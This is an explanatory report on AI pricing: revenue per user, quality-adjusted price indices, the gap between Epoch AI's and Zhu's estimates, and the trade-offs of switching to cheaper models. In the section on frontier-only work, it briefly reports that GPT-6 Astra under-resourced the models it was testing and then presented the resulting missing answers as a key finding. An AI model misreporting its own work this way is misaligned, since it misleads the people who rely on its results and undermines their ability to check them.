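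Most of that increase came before August. SaaStr reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, and estimates that growth then slowed to roughly 3% or 4% a month. The slowdown may not show in third-quarter revenue, which includes the full effect of growth in May and June.

OpenAI's revenue averages roughly $33 per person a year, or about $2.80 a month, across everyone who uses its products each week. This is its yearly revenue rate of $40 billion (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*) divided by its 1.2 billion weekly users (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

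Even that is too high for the average ChatGPT user, because the revenue includes what businesses pay for API access and employee accounts. To tell whether spending per user is rising, one would also need both figures for an earlier date, with business sales excluded at both dates. If many people joined without paying, the average could fall even while every paying customer spent more.

### What consumers pay

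The same two OpenAI figures put an upper limit on the share of users who pay $20 a month or more. If all $40 billion came from people paying exactly $20 a month, there would be about 167 million of them, or 14% of weekly users. Much of the revenue comes from other sources, so the share must be lower. At least six in seven weekly users therefore pay less than $20 a month, and many of them pay nothing.

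Stewart reports that the share of people who use AI nearly every day has more than doubled, but heavier use costs users nothing extra on a free account or within the limits of a flat-rate plan.

Consumer spending can still rise if more people subscribe, if subscribers move to more expensive plans or buy extra usage, or if people take out a second subscription. A small minority can raise the average a lot. If 20 subscribers each pay $20 a month and one switches to a $200 plan, the average rises 45%, from $20 to $29. A company could therefore report strong growth in revenue per subscriber even if almost all of its subscribers paid the same as before.

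Someone who pays $20 for ChatGPT and then adds a $20 plan from Anthropic has doubled their AI spending, but neither company's revenue per subscriber has changed. Company accounts would not show the increase even if they listed subscribers by plan, but bank and card records would, because they cover everything a household pays.

Total revenue and weekly user counts do not show any of these changes. It is impossible to tell whether consumer spending is rising or falling without subscriber numbers for each plan at two dates, or household payment records over time.

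### Verdicts as of early December 2026

| Group | Is spending per user rising? | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at the median firm that buys AI | Rising, from a very low level | October 2026 |
| Employees at the top 10% of firms | Flat, after a rise in September | October 2026 |
| Employees at the top 1% of firms | Rising again after a fall in August | October 2026 |
| Consumers who pay for a subscription | Unknown | – |
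| All users, including those who pay nothing | Unknown; under $3 a month at OpenAI | Autumn 2026 |

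## Why does the average price not follow the cost of fixed performance?

The average price depends on which models customers choose. When a cheaper model of the same quality goes on sale, the cost of fixed performance falls immediately, whether or not anyone switches to it. The average price falls only if customers switch, and it rises if enough of them move to a better, more expensive model instead.

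### A minimum and an average

Suppose that each model on sale has a benchmark score and a cost per task. (A model with two effort settings counts as two models.) The two quantities are then:

*fixed-performance cost = the lowest cost per task among all models that reach the set score*

*average price per task = the sum, over all models, of each model's share of tasks × its cost per task*

Customers' choices appear only in the second formula, as the shares. The set score appears only in the first.

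In a hypothetical example, a firm runs 100 tasks in year 0 at $1.00 each. By year 1, the cost of the same performance has fallen 13-fold, to 7.7 cents per task. A new frontier model does the tasks better and costs $1.50 per task. The firm still has 100 tasks, and its bill depends on how many it moves to the new model.

| Tasks moved to the frontier model (invented) | Total bill in year 1 | Average per task | Change from year 0 |
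|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.70 | 7.7 cents | –92% |
| 50 | $78.85 | 79 cents | –21% |
| 80 | $121.54 | $1.22 | +22% |
| 100 | $150.00 | $1.50 | +50% |

The cost of fixed performance is the same in every row. If a firm kept all its tasks at the old level, its bill would fall by $92.30. Moving 80 tasks to the new level adds $113.84, so the bill rises by $21.54 overall. The average price rises if the firm moves more than about 65% of its tasks.

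The average price can rise without any provider raising its prices. Suppose the better model was already on sale in year 0 for $2.00 a task, and the firm thought it too expensive. A year later, every price on the market has fallen, but the firm's average price has risen 22% because it decided the better model was worth buying at $1.50.

The example probably understates the price of frontier models. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer, even as the price of a fixed score fell. If the frontier model in the example cost $3.00 a task, moving 32% of the tasks to it would be enough to raise the average. At $18.00 a task, 5% would be enough.

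In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one API. They found that the price of the best performance available in 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold by late 2025, while the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant. They checked many of their findings against data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

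The average price can stay flat without customers buying the very best models, if buyers in the middle of the market keep moving to better models as the whole range improves. Demirer and colleagues found that when tokens are ranked by the intelligence of the model used, even those at the 90th percentile came from models well below the best available.

Many buyers also pay more than the minimum for the quality they get. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark results, but they never reached 30% of the tokens used. If a closed model costs $1.00 and an equally good open one costs 10 cents, and 30% of the tokens go to the open one, the average price is 73 cents, more than seven times the minimum. Either benchmarks don't measure something that buyers value, or many buyers don't look for the cheapest option.

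The average price sometimes falls. Among Ramp's business customers, the effective price per token fell 48% between late February and late October 2026. But at Epoch AI's average rate of decline, 47% per quarter, it would have fallen about 82% in those eight months. The comparison is rough because Ramp's figure is per token and Epoch AI's is per question.

### How price indices deal with new models

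The average price can change because prices change or because people buy products of different quality. Economists who study computers have had to separate these two effects for decades, since a new computer often costs the same as the old one but is much faster. They have two main ways of doing so.

A matched-model index compares prices in two months using only the products on sale in both. It averages their price changes and links the monthly results into a chain. The method never compares unlike products, but it gives a new product no weight until its second month, so when a new product is better value than the one it replaces, the index does not capture the improvement. Statistical agencies use this method for software by default.

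A hedonic index uses a statistical model to estimate how much buyers pay for quality, then calculates how prices would have changed if quality had stayed the same. It can include a new product from its first month if the statistician has some measure of its quality.

In this invented market, each extra step of quality doubles the price. Providers never change a model's price, but they replace the model with a better one at the same price.

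| Quality of model (invented) | Price in the first year | Price in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | withdrawn |
| 2 | $2 | $1 |
| 3 | $4 | $2 |
| 4 | not yet on sale | $4 |

The average list price is $2.33 in both years. If providers replace their models one at a time, the matched-model index also stays the same, because each model keeps its price until it is withdrawn. But buyers who want quality 2 or quality 3 now pay half as much, and the hedonic index falls by half.

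With prices in natural logarithms, the calculation behind the hedonic result is:

*change in quality-adjusted price = change in average price – (price of one step of quality × average gain in quality)*

In the invented market, the average price stays the same while the average model improves by one step of quality. Each step doubles what a model is worth, which adds 0.69 to the logarithm of its value. Subtracting 0.69 from the logarithm of the price means that the quality-adjusted price halves. This result depends entirely on the quality scale. If a step made a model worth only 41% more, the same improvement would count as a 29% fall.

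### Quality-adjusted prices since January 2025

Zhu, at the University of Oxford, built both kinds of index for AI models sold through APIs. The data contain 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, from February 2024 to August 2026. Most of the price history comes from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis web pages. Zhu combined each model's input and output prices into a single price, counting three input tokens for every output token.

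The measure of quality was harder to build. No benchmark covers every model, and older benchmarks stop being useful once most new models get nearly everything right. Zhu therefore used 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to estimate a single capability number for each of 782 models. The estimate rests on this equation:

*logit(score) = a × (capability – difficulty) + error*

The logit of a score is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own *a*, which is larger for benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. Zhu fixed the scale by giving GPQA Diamond a difficulty of 0 and an *a* of 1. Ignoring the error, a model with a capability of 0 would score 50% on that exam, and one with a capability of 1 would score 73%.

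The scale uses ten benchmarks to link older and newer models. Each had results for at least ten models from before July 2024 and ten from after it, and could still distinguish between the recent ones. The method is like comparing pupils from different years who sat mostly different exams, by using the few exams that both years sat. A flaw in these shared benchmarks would make every comparison between older and newer models less reliable.

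Zhu estimated the price of capability and the effect of each month on prices, using about 500 models that had both a price and a capability estimate. Zhu did this in overlapping 13-month periods because the price of capability changed too much for longer ones. If the capability estimates are taken at face value, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much in the earliest period, but only 1.9 times as much in the latest.

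These are the results for January 2025 to July 2026:

| Measure | Change per year, in logs | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | –0.07 | –7% |
| Average list price of models on sale | +0.07 | +7% |
| Quality-adjusted (hedonic) index | –0.51 | –40% |
| Quality-adjusted index without six suspect benchmarks | –0.34 | –29% |

The average list price rose slightly, so all of the quality-adjusted decline comes from better models. In the equation above, the average price rose by 0.07 a year and the gain in capability was worth 0.58, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.51. This is close to the invented market, in which providers replaced each model with a better one at the same price. A statistical agency that followed only existing models would have recorded a fall of 7% a year and missed most of the change.

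The estimated fall of 40% a year is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). The decline was also uneven. Two of the 18 monthly changes account for half of it, and starting the series a month later reduces the yearly fall from 40% to 35% (0.51 to 0.43 in logs).

All of the decline came in 2025. From January to July 2026, the index's monthly changes add up to a rise of 0.05, with an interval from –0.19 to +0.28. Someone who bought AI through an API in the first half of 2026 would therefore have seen little sign in list prices that capability was getting cheaper. This is consistent with the fall in Ramp's effective price, because much of that fall came in August or later and some of it came from customers switching to cheaper models.

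#### The six suspect benchmarks

Zhu also checked whether the ten linking benchmarks measured capability in the same way for older and newer models. If a benchmark's questions had leaked into training data, recent models would do better on it than their results on other benchmarks predicted. Six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested showed this pattern. It is consistent with leakage but doesn't prove it, because models from different years also differ in other ways. A more direct test would compare models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten are older than nearly every model in the data.

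Removing the six barely changed the ranking of the models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998), but it slowed the yearly fall in the quality-adjusted index from 0.51 to 0.34, and the interval around the new figure includes zero. When Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, removing the six slowed the fall much more, from 0.89 to 0.38.

The index can change even if the ranking of models stays the same, because the index depends on the distances between models. In the version with exact estimates, a model one standard deviation more capable typically cost 2.7 times as much when the scale included all ten benchmarks, and 1.6 times as much without the six benchmarks. The models improved by almost the same amount on both scales, but the improvement was worth less money on the scale without the six.

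The size of the effect is uncertain. In the main estimate, the interval for the slowdown of 0.17 includes zero. Across the methods Zhu tried, removing the six alters the yearly rate by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. The factor of about 1.6 mentioned earlier came from the first version of the paper and is near the top of that range. In every central estimate Zhu used for this comparison, quality-adjusted prices still fell several times faster than the matched-model index.

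#### List prices are not what people paid

Neither of these indices measures the average price customers paid, because both use list prices and give a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as a popular one. They also leave out consumer subscriptions and image, audio and video models.

Zhu could check the effect of popularity for only 56 models, in 2025. Their quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year when every model counted equally, and about 22-fold when each counted in proportion to the tokens people used. These models are clearly unusual, since even the lower figure is far above the 1.7-fold yearly fall for the full set. But the check suggests that people may favour models whose price has fallen fastest for their quality. If that holds more widely, the full set's fall of about 40% a year understates how quickly the typical token became better value.

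#### The OECD's index

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a similar measure. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it and reported a fall of about 80% in two years. The paper also plots an "AI Economic Frontier", a line through the models with the best combination of price and performance each month. On average, cheaper and better models replaced 30% of the models on this line every month.

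The OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, updated the index for language models. The index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly twofold a year. This is somewhat faster than Zhu's main estimate but within its interval, and the OECD's period includes 2024, which Zhu's does not. Both rates are far below 13-fold.

The OECD measures prices per token but warns in its brief that the effective cost of using AI may still rise, because agents use many more tokens per task.

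### The withdrawn finding about completed tasks

The first version of Zhu's paper, dated 1 September 2026, reported that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew this finding in the revised version of November 2026 because the data do not establish it. Many online summaries still repeat the finding.

The first version also reported a larger fall in quality-adjusted token prices, of 0.73 log points a year, meaning that prices roughly halved each year. Earlier comparisons with Epoch AI's figure used both results, but neither result is still valid.

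The token-price figure changed because Zhu had taken prices up to July 2026 from archived pages but August prices from live ones. The index fell sharply in August, even though the median price change was zero among the 203 models with a price in both months. The change of source caused the apparent fall, so the revised series stops in July.

The price per task has a more serious problem. Zhu calculated this price by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens the model used on a standard set of tasks. Artificial Analysis measured these token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu also applied them to earlier months. About two-thirds of the observations therefore combine an older price with a later token count. If a provider made a model more concise in spring 2026, the calculation would use the lower token count for the winter too and would not show the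 saving.

The revised paper has three versions of the series, which start at different dates because their estimation periods differ in length. One rises by 0.31 a year in logs from April 2025, another rises by 0.79 from September 2025, and the third falls by 0.48 from March 2026. All three intervals include zero, so the price of a completed task may have risen or fallen. To find out which, someone would have to measure token use every month.

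### Why Epoch AI's figure is so much higher

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold yearly decline is about 2.6 in natural logarithms, five times Zhu's 0.51. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what they measured.

Epoch AI tracked the lowest price for a given benchmark score, while Zhu averaged prices across the market. If five models with the same score each cost $10 per million tokens, and a sixth with that score launches at 77 cents while the others keep their prices, the lowest price falls 13-fold. The average of the logarithms of all six prices falls by 0.43, so the hedonic index falls 35%. The matched-model index does not change. These are all correct measurements of the same market, despite their different rates of decline.

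*The Price of Progress* reports that prices fell nearly twice as fast among models that were the cheapest for their benchmark score at release as among all models. Some other providers aim for quick responses or for abilities the benchmark doesn't measure, so they aren't necessarily inefficient.

Epoch AI also measured the cost of answering a question, while Zhu's main index measures the price of a token. When a new model gives an equally good answer in fewer tokens, the saving lowers only the cost per answer. In the 725-fold example, using fewer tokens accounted for nearly half of the decline on a log scale, which a price per token does not reflect.

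A rough calculation suggests that these two differences could explain most of the gap. If nearly half of Epoch AI's 2.6 came from fewer tokens, as in that example, the price per token would account for about 1.4. Using the adjustment from *The Price of Progress* to move from the cheapest models to all models would reduce this to about 0.7, which is within Zhu's interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The calculation uses one number from a single striking example and another from a different set of models, so it shows only that the figures are compatible.

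The periods also differ, since Epoch AI's data start in 2023 and Zhu's index starts in January 2025. This probably matters less, because the 725-fold drop in the lowest cost of passing a science exam took place almost entirely within the months that Zhu covers, while the average list price of a model rose.

Zhu's prices per task also cannot be used to check Epoch AI's result, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score between April 2025 and July 2026.

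The choice between these figures matters most when someone uses a price index to work out how much AI people are buying. Suppose a country's spending on AI doubles in a year. If the price falls 7%, the quantity bought rises 2.2-fold. If it falls 40%, the quantity rises 3.3-fold, counting better models as more AI. A 13-fold fall would imply a 26-fold rise, but that would be right only if customers kept buying the old level of performance and always switched to the cheapest way of getting it.

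## Why do buyers pay for the newest models, and what do they save by switching?

When a better model comes out, many customers switch to it, even though the old level of performance has just become much cheaper. Mistakes often cost them more than tokens do, and the best models still fail at much of the work people want to give them. Some businesses switched to cheaper models in 2026, and a firm with a lot of routine work can cut most of its token bill by doing so.

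### Does demand follow the best model?

Ethan Ding, who runs the data-analysis start-up TextQL, argued in his August 2025 essay *Tokens are getting more expensive* that prices fall only for models customers no longer want. He wrote that nearly all demand moves to the best model as soon as it comes out, and that this model costs about as much as the previous best one did. Since each task was also using more tokens, he expected AI start-ups' costs to rise. Many of these start-ups were then selling subscriptions at a loss and expected to become profitable as tokens got about ten times cheaper every year.

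Some buyers did pay for the newest models soon after release in 2026. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) describes running a personal agent on Anthropic's models, making Claude Fable 5 the default after its June release, and paying for OpenAI's coding tool again within a week of GPT-6 Astra's September launch. Even in that setup, Fable directs the work and smaller models do most of it.

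Ding's description was less accurate for businesses as a whole. Among Ramp's customers, frontier models accounted for about 45% of usage in September but 68% of spending, so his description matched their spending better than their token usage.

### When mistakes cost more than tokens

A better model is worth its higher price if it prevents enough costly mistakes:

*extra price per task < fall in error rate × cost of one error*

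Suppose Nora checks 200 leases a month and pays $28 more for the best model than she would for the small one. One lease in ten contains a faulty clause. Of those 20 clauses, the small model finds 16 and the best model finds 19, so she pays about $9 for each extra one found. A faulty clause in a signed lease could easily cost her hundreds of dollars. The small model would be good enough if she were looking for spelling mistakes.

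Errors in office work mostly take up the time of whoever has to find and fix them. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from data he supplied, then gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The article still had so many small errors that he felt he would be better off starting again. The time he spent on those comments was almost certainly worth far more than the price of the tokens.

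In *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, Toloka, which sells data for training and testing AI, measured how reliably agents carried out tasks governed by company policies. Fable 5 came first and cost $4.24 a task, while DeepSeek V4 cost $0.40. If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, Fable 5 makes up the $3.84 difference by saving about four minutes of checking and correction per task.

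Toloka concludes instead that paying more for a top model buys very little extra reliability, because cheap models already provide most of it. That is right for work where mistakes are easy to catch. A few more failures hardly matter if a program can check the answer and run the task again, but they matter a lot if a person has to read every result to find them.

### Work that only the best models can do

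For some work, buyers have no cheaper model to switch to. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard a paying client would accept. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% when the index began.

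Assuming Fable could complete every project Opus could, nearly half of the projects Fable completed were ones Opus could not. A client with one of those projects gains nothing from Opus's lower price. But Fable failed on more than five projects in six.

The best model's advantage varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost 60% less per token. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Astra scored 64.6% and Sol scored 22.4%. On the GPQA Diamond exam, they scored 96.0% and 94.6%. A buyer with questions like those on the exam would have paid two and a half times as much per token for a model that scored 1.4 percentage points higher.

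On tasks in ordinary business software, a lighter model may do almost as well as a leading one. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested agents on multi-step tasks in areas such as human resources and customer service. Fable 5 scored 51%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's lighter range, scored 50%. The best open-weight (downloadable) model, GLM-5.2, scored 43%.

Those scores also show how much room models have to improve, and Epoch AI found the same when it tested models on its own staff's work. Ho began in February with three of his tasks, and the models failed all of them. By October the test had grown to 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research design. Stewart reports that six models each had one attempt at each task without human help, with their own workspace and Google account and roughly the context a new employee would have.

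In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch AI would apply to an employee. The paper counts this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models, and a reader who didn't know the subject might well have believed it.

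Epoch AI repeated the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small and unusual sample, but they help explain why buyers keep switching to newer models, since a better model saves staff time as long as they have to correct the best model's work.

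That reason disappears once a model is good enough for the task. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. For this task, they would gain little from a model that made better charts, but they would save money by switching to a cheaper one that made equally good charts.

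Many tasks have probably reached that point. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. So they built their benchmark around fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out real estate, so they might disagree with Nora's choice.

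### Has the best model become more expensive?

This table gives launch prices per million tokens for the leading general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column combines input and output prices using Zhu's ratio of three input tokens to one output token.

| Launch | Model | Input | Output | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 | $60 | $37.50 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | $11.02 | $32.68 | $16.44 |
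| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $10 | $30 | $15.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | $15 | $75 | $30.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $5 | $15 | $7.50 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3 | $15 | $6.00 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | $15 | $60 | $26.25 |
| April 2025 | o3 | $10 | $40 | $17.50 |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | $15 | $75 | $30.00 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 | $3.44 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 | $25 | $10.00 |
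| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | $4.81 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $11.25 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $20.00 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $20.00 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $16.00 |

The table omits some intermediate releases, including GPT-4.5, a short-lived preview that OpenAI priced at $75 and $150 in February 2025. It ends with the model just before OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra.

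The price of the best model fell unevenly until late 2025 and then rose. OpenAI's combined price fell 11-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, then rose almost sixfold in 13 months. Anthropic's doubled between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI had matched the price of Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic then charged less for Fable 5.2, at $8 and $40 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

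Ding's claim that the best model keeps its price was therefore wrong at first. GPT-5, released the same month as his essay, is the cheapest model in the table. A year later, the claim was wrong because the price had risen, and a customer who always wanted OpenAI's best model paid eight times as much for input and five times as much for output.

Much of the rise in 2026 came from new, more expensive tiers. Anthropic put Fable above Opus, while the price of Opus fell from $15 and $75 in May 2025 to $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. OpenAI put Astra above Sol. According to Yotta Labs (2026), a company that sells computing services, Astra launched at twice the previous flagship's list price and soon cost five times as much as the new Sol. Customers who always bought the best model therefore paid more, even though those who stayed with Opus as new versions came out paid much less each year.

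A higher list price doesn't always mean a higher cost per task. OpenAI, which sells Astra, argues that the model completes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. In Toloka's test, Fable 5 cost $4.24 a task while Claude Opus 4.7 cost $7.22, even though Fable's list price was twice as high. The result may not carry over to other work. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* found that published comparisons disagreed about which of the two was cheaper, because the cost depends on the prompt, the effort setting, the use of cached text and the software around the model.

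### How much progress comes from spending more?

*The Price of Progress* combined two sets of records to measure both the falling cost of a given benchmark score and the rising cost of the best one. Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT used archived pages from Artificial Analysis to collect the lowest price at which any provider sold each model between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests to get the cost of running a whole benchmark, including the model's reasoning tokens.

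They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

*log(cost of running the benchmark) = constant + a × logit(score) + b × time*

The value of *b* shows how cost changes over time for models with the same score. The main estimates cover only cost-effective models, which are those that no earlier model beat on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval | Open-weight models only |
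|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models |

The 5- to 10-fold range is a rounded summary of these estimates. The GPQA estimate is the best supported, with 138 prices for 93 models in the full data. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 prices for 19 models, and its interval is so wide that the cost may not have fallen at all. Like Epoch AI, the MIT researchers found that costs fell fastest for high scores. The decline was 31-fold a year in the top group of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold in the bottom group.

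Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to estimate how much of the decline came from better algorithms. Any company can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If the price for a given score still falls, the likely causes are better hardware and better algorithms. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, or a factor of 1.4. Dividing the open-weight figures in the table by 1.4 leaves a fall of about 3-fold a year. They attribute the remaining fall to algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and more efficient model designs.

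That estimate depends heavily on the choice of models. Among all open-weight models, not just the cost-effective ones, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware alone. A buyer who picks an open model without comparing prices therefore can't count on a 3-fold gain.

In the paper's data, about half of the progress on GPQA came with higher spending. Among the cost-effective models, the logit of the score rose by 1.30 a year. Among models that cost the same to run, it rose by 0.68 a year, so the other 48% of the rise came with more expensive runs. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. A customer who refused to pay more per question would still have got better answers each year, but would have missed nearly half of the improvement.

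The same calculation links spending to much less of the progress on the other benchmarks, 19% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on OTIS Mock AIME. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run, helped more with coding and competition mathematics.

Even on GPQA, the result does not hold for the seven models that set a new record when they came out. Their scores rose at the same rate with or without the adjustment for cost. Seven models are too few to separate the effects of time and money when both rise together, so the "half" applies to cost-effective models in general. It is also a correlation, which does not prove that spending caused the gains.

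*The Price of Progress* also explains how the cost of running record-setting models could rise 3- to 18-fold a year while prices fell. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. The researchers worry that if this continues, only people and organisations with large budgets will be able to use the best models.

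### What buyers save by moving down

A buyer who can wait for a newer model can pay much less for similar performance. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra had come out about ten weeks earlier. A firm that had spent $1,000 a month on Astra, and needed nothing better, could expect to pay about $150 for similar work. This drop of about 85% is steeper than Epoch AI's average of 66% per quarter for newly reached scores.

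But models with the same overall score can get different results on a particular job, so a firm that chooses between them on the index alone could make an expensive mistake. On an earlier version of the same index, OpenAI reports 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra solved nearly three times as many of the scientific computing tasks. On AutomationBench, a test of business automation, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol scored 18.1%.

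Customers sometimes save without switching models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model, by 80%, from an implied $1 for input and $6 for output to $0.20 and $1.20. A firm already using Luna saw its bill fall by four-fifths with no testing and no change in quality. On 22 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, which it lists at $0.10 and $0.50, one-hundredth of the price of GPT-6 Astra. Customers who moved from the older Luna to the new one cut their price per token by at least another half.

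A price cut on a lower-tier model saves little for a firm that spends mostly on the top models. If a firm spends $900 a month on Astra and $100 on Luna, cutting Luna's price by 80% lowers the total bill by $80, or 8%. Moving a tenth of the Astra work to a model that costs a fifth as much saves about $72.

#### Defaults

People rarely compare prices when they open a chat window, so a company's default model probably affects its bill more than any advice to staff. When OpenAI launched Astra, it was off by default in Enterprise workspaces, and each customer's administrator had to turn it on. Kharazian reports that some firms used the same kind of control to make cheaper models the default.

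Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, smaller models for simple or well-defined work, and its best model, Fable 5.2, for the hardest technical projects. Opus costs half as much per token as Fable. A firm that used only Fable would therefore save 35% by moving 70% of its tokens to Opus, provided that both models used the same number of tokens.

Mowshowitz thinks this advice is sensible for anyone using a lot of tokens, but that people with less work should not have to think hard about which model to use. That seems right, because if someone would save $3 a month by matching the model to each task, even a few minutes spent deciding could be worth more than the savings. Sometimes the cheaper model is also better. For example, Mowshowitz prefers Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 for editing.

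#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models offer some of the largest savings. In Toloka's test, DeepSeek V4 cost less than a tenth as much per task as Fable 5. By November 2025, according to *The Price of Progress*, open models had become the cheapest way to reach most low and mid-range scores on GPQA, while closed models had the highest scores.

How much quality a buyer loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on the job. Stewart reports that in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model in October 2026 scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A firm that was happy with its results in spring might expect to switch and save money without losing quality. But open-weight models struggled in Epoch AI's staff tasks, even with well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, which suggests that benchmarks can make them look closer to the best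 closed models than they are in practice.

### The cost of making a switch

Suppose an insurer uses GPT-6 Astra to extract names, dates and amounts from 20,000 claims letters a month. Each letter takes 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, which costs 10 cents. At OpenAI's list prices, the same tokens would cost 2 cents on GPT-6 Sol and a tenth of a cent on GPT-6 Luna. The insurer's actual saving would also depend on testing and errors.

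The insurer tests both on 500 old letters for which it knows the right answers. Astra gets something wrong in 2% of letters, Sol in 2.5% and Luna in 5%. Staff notice the mistakes when they process the claims, and correcting each one costs about $5 in staff time.

| Monthly cost for 20,000 letters (invented error rates) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $2,000 | $400 | $20 |
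| Letters with a mistake | 400 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correcting mistakes | $2,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Total | $4,000 | $2,900 | $5,020 |

Switching to Luna cuts the insurer's token bill by 99% but leaves the insurer worse off overall. Switching to Sol cuts the token bill by 80% but reduces the total cost by only 28%, or $1,100 a month.

Switching to Sol also has a one-off cost of about $4,200, which the insurer earns back in just under four months. Nearly all of it is labour, as an engineer spends 40 hours at $100 an hour preparing the test, rewriting the instructions for the new model and comparing results. Running the test letters through both models costs about $10, and running Sol alongside Astra for the first two weeks costs another $200.

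A firm with a tenth as many letters would save $110 a month. Its engineer would need just as long to test the switch, so switching would take about three years to pay for itself, and by then OpenAI would probably have replaced both models several times. This firm would do better to stay with Astra until it has more letters or a cheaper way to test.

The larger insurer should find the second switch easier because it already has the 500 letters and the software to compare results. Checking the next model might take the engineer a day, or $800. If that model made no more mistakes than Sol and halved the token bill again, the insurer would save $200 a month and recover the cost in four months. A third switch that halved the bill once more would save only $100 a month and take eight months to recover the same cost. Each new price cut saves less money, while the engineer's day costs the same, so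 even a careful buyer will eventually stop switching to cheaper models.

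## How much do reasoning tokens and agents add to the cost of a task?

A task can get more expensive while tokens get cheaper if it uses enough additional tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a task that uses 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents. If the price drops to $3 and the task now uses 10,000 tokens, it costs 3 cents, so the buyer pays 50% more after a 70% price cut. After a 70% cut, a task costs more if it uses more than about 3.3 times as many tokens as before.

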